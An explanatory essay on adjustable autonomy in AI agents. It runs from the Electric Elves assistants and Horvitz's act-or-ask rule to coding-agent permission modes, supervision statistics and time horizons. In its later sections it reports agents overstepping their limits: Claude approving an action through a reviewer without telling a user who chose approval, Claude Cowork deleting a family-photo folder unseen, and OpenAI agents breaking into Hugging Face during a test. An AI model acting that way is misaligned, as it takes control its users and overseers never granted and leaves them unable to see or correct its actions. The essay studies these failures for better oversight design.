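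### The assistant that cancelled the research meeting

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system that their research group at the University of Southern California used every day in 2000. Each user had an agent named Friday, which told colleagues when its user would be late for a meeting, ordered lunch and could volunteer its user to give a talk. Satellite positioning showed roughly where the user was, but not what she intended. If she wasn't in the room when a meeting was due to start, Friday could announce that she wasn't coming, postpone the meeting or ask her. She knew whether she was coming, but she might not look at her handheld device for an hour.

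The first version learned from users' past answers which decisions to make and which to hand over to them. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so colleagues sat in a meeting room with no news. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided alone. This worked better but still led to some serious mistakes. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division's director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not reply within five minutes. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, and a fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

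The time limit kept Friday from waiting endlessly for the user. But when the user didn't reply in time, the decision went back to Friday, which had handed it over because it wasn't good enough at making that decision and still wasn't.

### Planning for no answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a "transfer-of-control strategy", in which the agent plans a sequence of steps. It can give the decision to someone for a limited time, take it back, or change the arrangement with the rest of the team, usually by postponing the meeting. A short strategy is to ask, wait five minutes, then act. A longer one is to ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, and act only if there is still no answer.

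To compare strategies, the agent must estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely each is to decide by a given time, and how much harm would come from keeping the others waiting or from postponing. The agent should take control back when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the user's better judgement.

A simplified example shows why no single time limit works. Suppose that the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting is 0.5 for the first minute and doubles with each further minute. The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply from their desks and an hour with only a handheld device. The chance of a reply in any given minute was therefore about 18 per cent at a desk and about 1.7 per cent with a handheld device. The expected benefit of waiting another minute is that chance multiplied by how much better the user's decision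 would be than Friday's.

| | Value of another minute, user at desk | Wait for | Value of another minute, user away | Wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor decision (user's is better by 8) | 1.5 | 2 minutes | 0.13 | Don't wait |
| Important decision (user's is better by 80) | 14.5 | 5 minutes | 1.3 | 2 minutes |

Five minutes is the right limit in only one of the four cases. If the decision is important and the user is away, Friday will probably have to make a poor decision after two minutes. But suppose it can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, with a penalty of 5. The chance of a reply in that time is about 22 per cent, which is worth 18 if the decision is important and 1.8 if it is minor. Friday should therefore postpone only if the decision is important.

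In the model, if each minute of waiting does the same harm and the user is equally likely to reply at any moment, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back, because its situation stays the same while it waits. Taking back control makes sense when waiting becomes more harmful or a reply becomes less likely.

The researchers built these estimates into software that chose the best step in each of 2,800 possible situations per meeting. The software effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. When the researchers varied the penalty for postponing, Friday asked its user most often at moderate levels. If the penalty was low, Friday postponed, and if it was very high, Friday could confidently decide against postponing.

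Users could also set their own limits. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask before acting in certain situations, such as when the user was in the office at the time of the meeting. Friday could therefore transfer control by itself, but only within limits that its user could change.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled, and the agents made at least half of those changes themselves. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the four kinds of mistake, and that the remaining errors were usually small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The researchers were among the system's users and judged its decisions themselves, so the trial is better evidence that the method was practical than that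 it was the best available.

Users adapted to the agents too. Some preferred to arrive a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

The full method was not always necessary. The group also used agents to choose who would present at its research meetings, and conditions hardly changed from one meeting to the next. The researchers replaced the software for that decision with three lines of code that gave the human leader some time to choose and then let the agent decide. The simpler code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full method would have.

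### What a question costs

Friday's users mostly knew the right answer, so the difficulty was getting it from them in time. An agent must also consider whether a question is worth the interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presents a rule for this, developed at Microsoft Research with an assistant named LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value.

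Suppose a correct action is worth 10, asking costs 2, and a mistake costs 90. If the user refuses a proposed action, there is no further cost. Let p be the probability that the action is right. The expected values are:

- act without asking: 10p − 90 × (1 − p)
- ask first: 10p − 2
- do nothing: 0

The value of a correct action appears in both of the first two lines, so it cancels when the agent compares them. Acting without asking is better when

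(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

If the penalty for a mistake is 90, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 97.8 per cent sure. If the penalty is 5, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. In both cases, the agent should do nothing when it is less than 20 per cent sure, because the burden of asking would then outweigh the expected benefit.

| Chance the action is right | Act, mistake costs 90 | Act, mistake costs 5 | Ask first | Do nothing |
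|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −3.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −40 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 95% | 5 | 9.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 9 | 9.85 | 7.9 | 0 |

An agent that is 95 per cent sure an action is right should ask first if a mistake would be serious, but not if it would be minor. The rule resembles the one for deferral in breast screening, except that the time spent checking is the user's rather than the radiologist's.

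A question is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else, and a missed opportunity to help matters more when she is in a hurry. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read long messages before accepting help with them, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, the animated character that had asked it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when she was more likely to want the help.

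An agent can also make its mistakes less harmful by doing less. When LookOut was unsure which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. An agent that drafts an email instead of sending it might reduce the harm of a mistake from 90 to 5, and could then go ahead when it is 60 per cent sure. Horvitz describes the design but reports no test of whether LookOut saved its users time.

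### Permission modes

Users of today's coding agents settle much of this in advance through permission settings. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code can only read files by default and must ask before it edits a file or runs a command. Users can change this for particular kinds of action or turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent take many steps without asking. They can also define a sandbox, an area of the computer where the agent works on its own. Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. The user can stop it at any time.

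As in the HAVEit cars, each setting determines the machine's control authority, and the user normally holds the change authority. Approving a scope in advance replaces many small questions with one decision. A sandbox also makes mistakes less harmful, which under Horvitz's rule is a good reason for the agent to ask less often.

Users do not always know which setting applies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines five current agents. Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked users for approval by default but also appeared to use a second AI system to review actions. Even when "Needs approval" was selected, Claude sometimes let this reviewer approve an action without telling the user, and in one case it created an email draft that way. ChatGPT's automatic checks, by contrast, seemed only to make permissions stricter.

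Creating a draft does little harm, so an agent following Horvitz's rule might well have done it without asking. But a user who selected "Needs approval" presumably believes that nothing happens without her approval. The pilots' spoken exchange guards against this kind of misunderstanding.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how people use these settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

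Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

The figures may also partly reflect which people kept using the agent. Anthropic published the data in February 2026 and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much were probably more willing to trust it from the start. The data show when people interrupted the agent, but not whether they caught the mistakes that mattered.

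People supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. Anthropic sampled actions that other companies' software took through its models and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, though a single one could do serious harm.

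### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code can also stop on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions).

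*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5 per cent. These independent data contradict Anthropic's conclusion that Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Users also pushed back after 46 per cent of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure.

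The two groups of users differ: programmers who publish their logs are probably unusually keen, while Anthropic covered a much larger range of customers. The researchers may also have counted questions differently. Neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and fail to ask necessary ones. The high rate of correction suggests that Claude should ask more, although some pushback is just how people work out what they want.

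In the open-source data, giving an agent more freedom was associated with more security weaknesses. When the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, a scanning program found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent both wrote it and 0.12 when people wrote it all. People who let an agent write everything may be working on less important projects or care less about security, so the comparison does not prove that the agent caused the difference. Users also kept 65 per cent of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the code was better or that users checked it less.

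### Approvals without checking

Horvitz's calculation assumes that a user who sees a bad proposal will refuse it. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure, a correct action is worth 10, a mistake is worth −90, and the interruption of asking subtracts 2. Asking is then worth 7.5, and acting unasked is worth 5. If the user catches only half of the mistakes, asking is worth 5.25. If she clicks "yes" without reading, asking is worth 3, less than acting unasked, because the question takes her time without preventing any mistakes.

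*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) states that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its setting suggests. It recommends checking how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice deliberately wrong ones, which the system blocks before any harm is done. The last check is the most informative, because a low rejection rate alone could mean either a careless reviewer or an excellent agent.

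*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks in less often once its user has a record of approving its work. In one test, after a simulated user approved 19 of 20 changes, the agent skipped some checks on low-risk plans. It kept asking about files that affect security, whatever the user had approved before. That exception is sensible because a person who approves everything without looking would produce the same record as a careful one. The test used simulated users and a single run per condition, so it mainly shows that the mechanism works as designed.

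In *Open Challenges in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a problem to a person, even an attentive one, is useless if they lack the context, time or expertise to deal with it. They recommend that designers of current agents return to the work on transfer-of-control strategies, which already accounts for delays and for people who do not reply. Their example is a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting, which is the same difficulty Friday had.

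An agent's handover can therefore fail in the same way as a car's. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long a person takes to regain competent control, not just to acknowledge the request, and recording what the agent does in the meantime. A driver who takes the wheel can at least see the road, but someone called in after an agent has worked for six hours may have hundreds of changes to read first.

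*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists several ways in which this relationship breaks down. These include boundary violations, in which the agent goes further than the user understood the task to allow, and failed handoffs, in which an attempt to stop the agent or take over does not restore human control. The right to stop an agent at any moment is of little use to a user who cannot see what it is doing. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, was tidying a user's desktop, and the user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

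### One model, several levels of ability

The act-or-ask rule depends on knowing how likely the agent is to be right, which varies greatly with the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. At an 80 per cent success rate, the model's time horizon was only about 3 hours.

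Both figures describe the same model. If a mistake costs 5 and a question costs 2, the threshold for acting unasked is 60 per cent, which the model would meet on a typical three-hour task but not on a typical 16-hour one. If a mistake costs 90, it should do neither without a check. Checking three hours of work costs more than answering a question, so the thresholds would be somewhat lower in practice. METR's tasks are also better defined than most real work, and a typical success rate is only a rough guide to a particular task.

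Anthropic thinks the gap between what models can do and how they are used shows that people could give them more freedom. METR had estimated that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Only 0.1 per cent of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would take, not how long the model runs. Some users probably could give models more freedom, but those who closely watch an agent that fails half the time on such long tasks may be right to do so.

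The companies' accounts of their own research suggest mixed results. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if the agents had succeeded in 80 per cent of such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 40 per cent without help.

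In the same month, Anthropic claimed in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, so the claim does not settle whether an AI can lead in the sense disputed over the rescue drones, which was having the final say. Both companies reported on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. An outside reviewer would want to know how often supervisors changed the direction of projects that Claude was counted as leading.

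### Withdrawing autonomy after an incident

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the scope of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, about a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

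OpenAI then gave its agents less freedom. It paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had dropped plans to release a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

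In the trauma unit, an attending could take over during the case because he was watching the patient. OpenAI had the same right to intervene but did not notice in time. It then had to pause whole classes of models because it could no longer be confident which tasks were safe to leave to them, and this stopped useful work as well as risky work. A company that can see an agent exceed its scope in the first minute can take back just that task.

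The consistency rule does not catch this kind of failure, because these agents had more ability than authority. They failed by exercising control that nobody had given them. An organisation can usually rely on training, loyalty and the threat of dismissal to keep people's control within their authority. With a software agent, it depends on the agent's own restraint and on technical barriers, so a written permission limits the agent only as far as those two work. A sandbox is therefore safer than an instruction, provided the agent cannot get out of it.

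Responsibility could depend on whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope. A user who switches on automatic approval for a folder should expect to answer for ordinary mistakes inside it, because she chose the setting and could have checked the work. If the agent acts outside the folder, the maker should answer, since the user had neither the authority nor the ability to prevent it. The case of the family photos falls between these two, because the user asked the agent to clean up, but the maker designed it to remove files without showing which ones.
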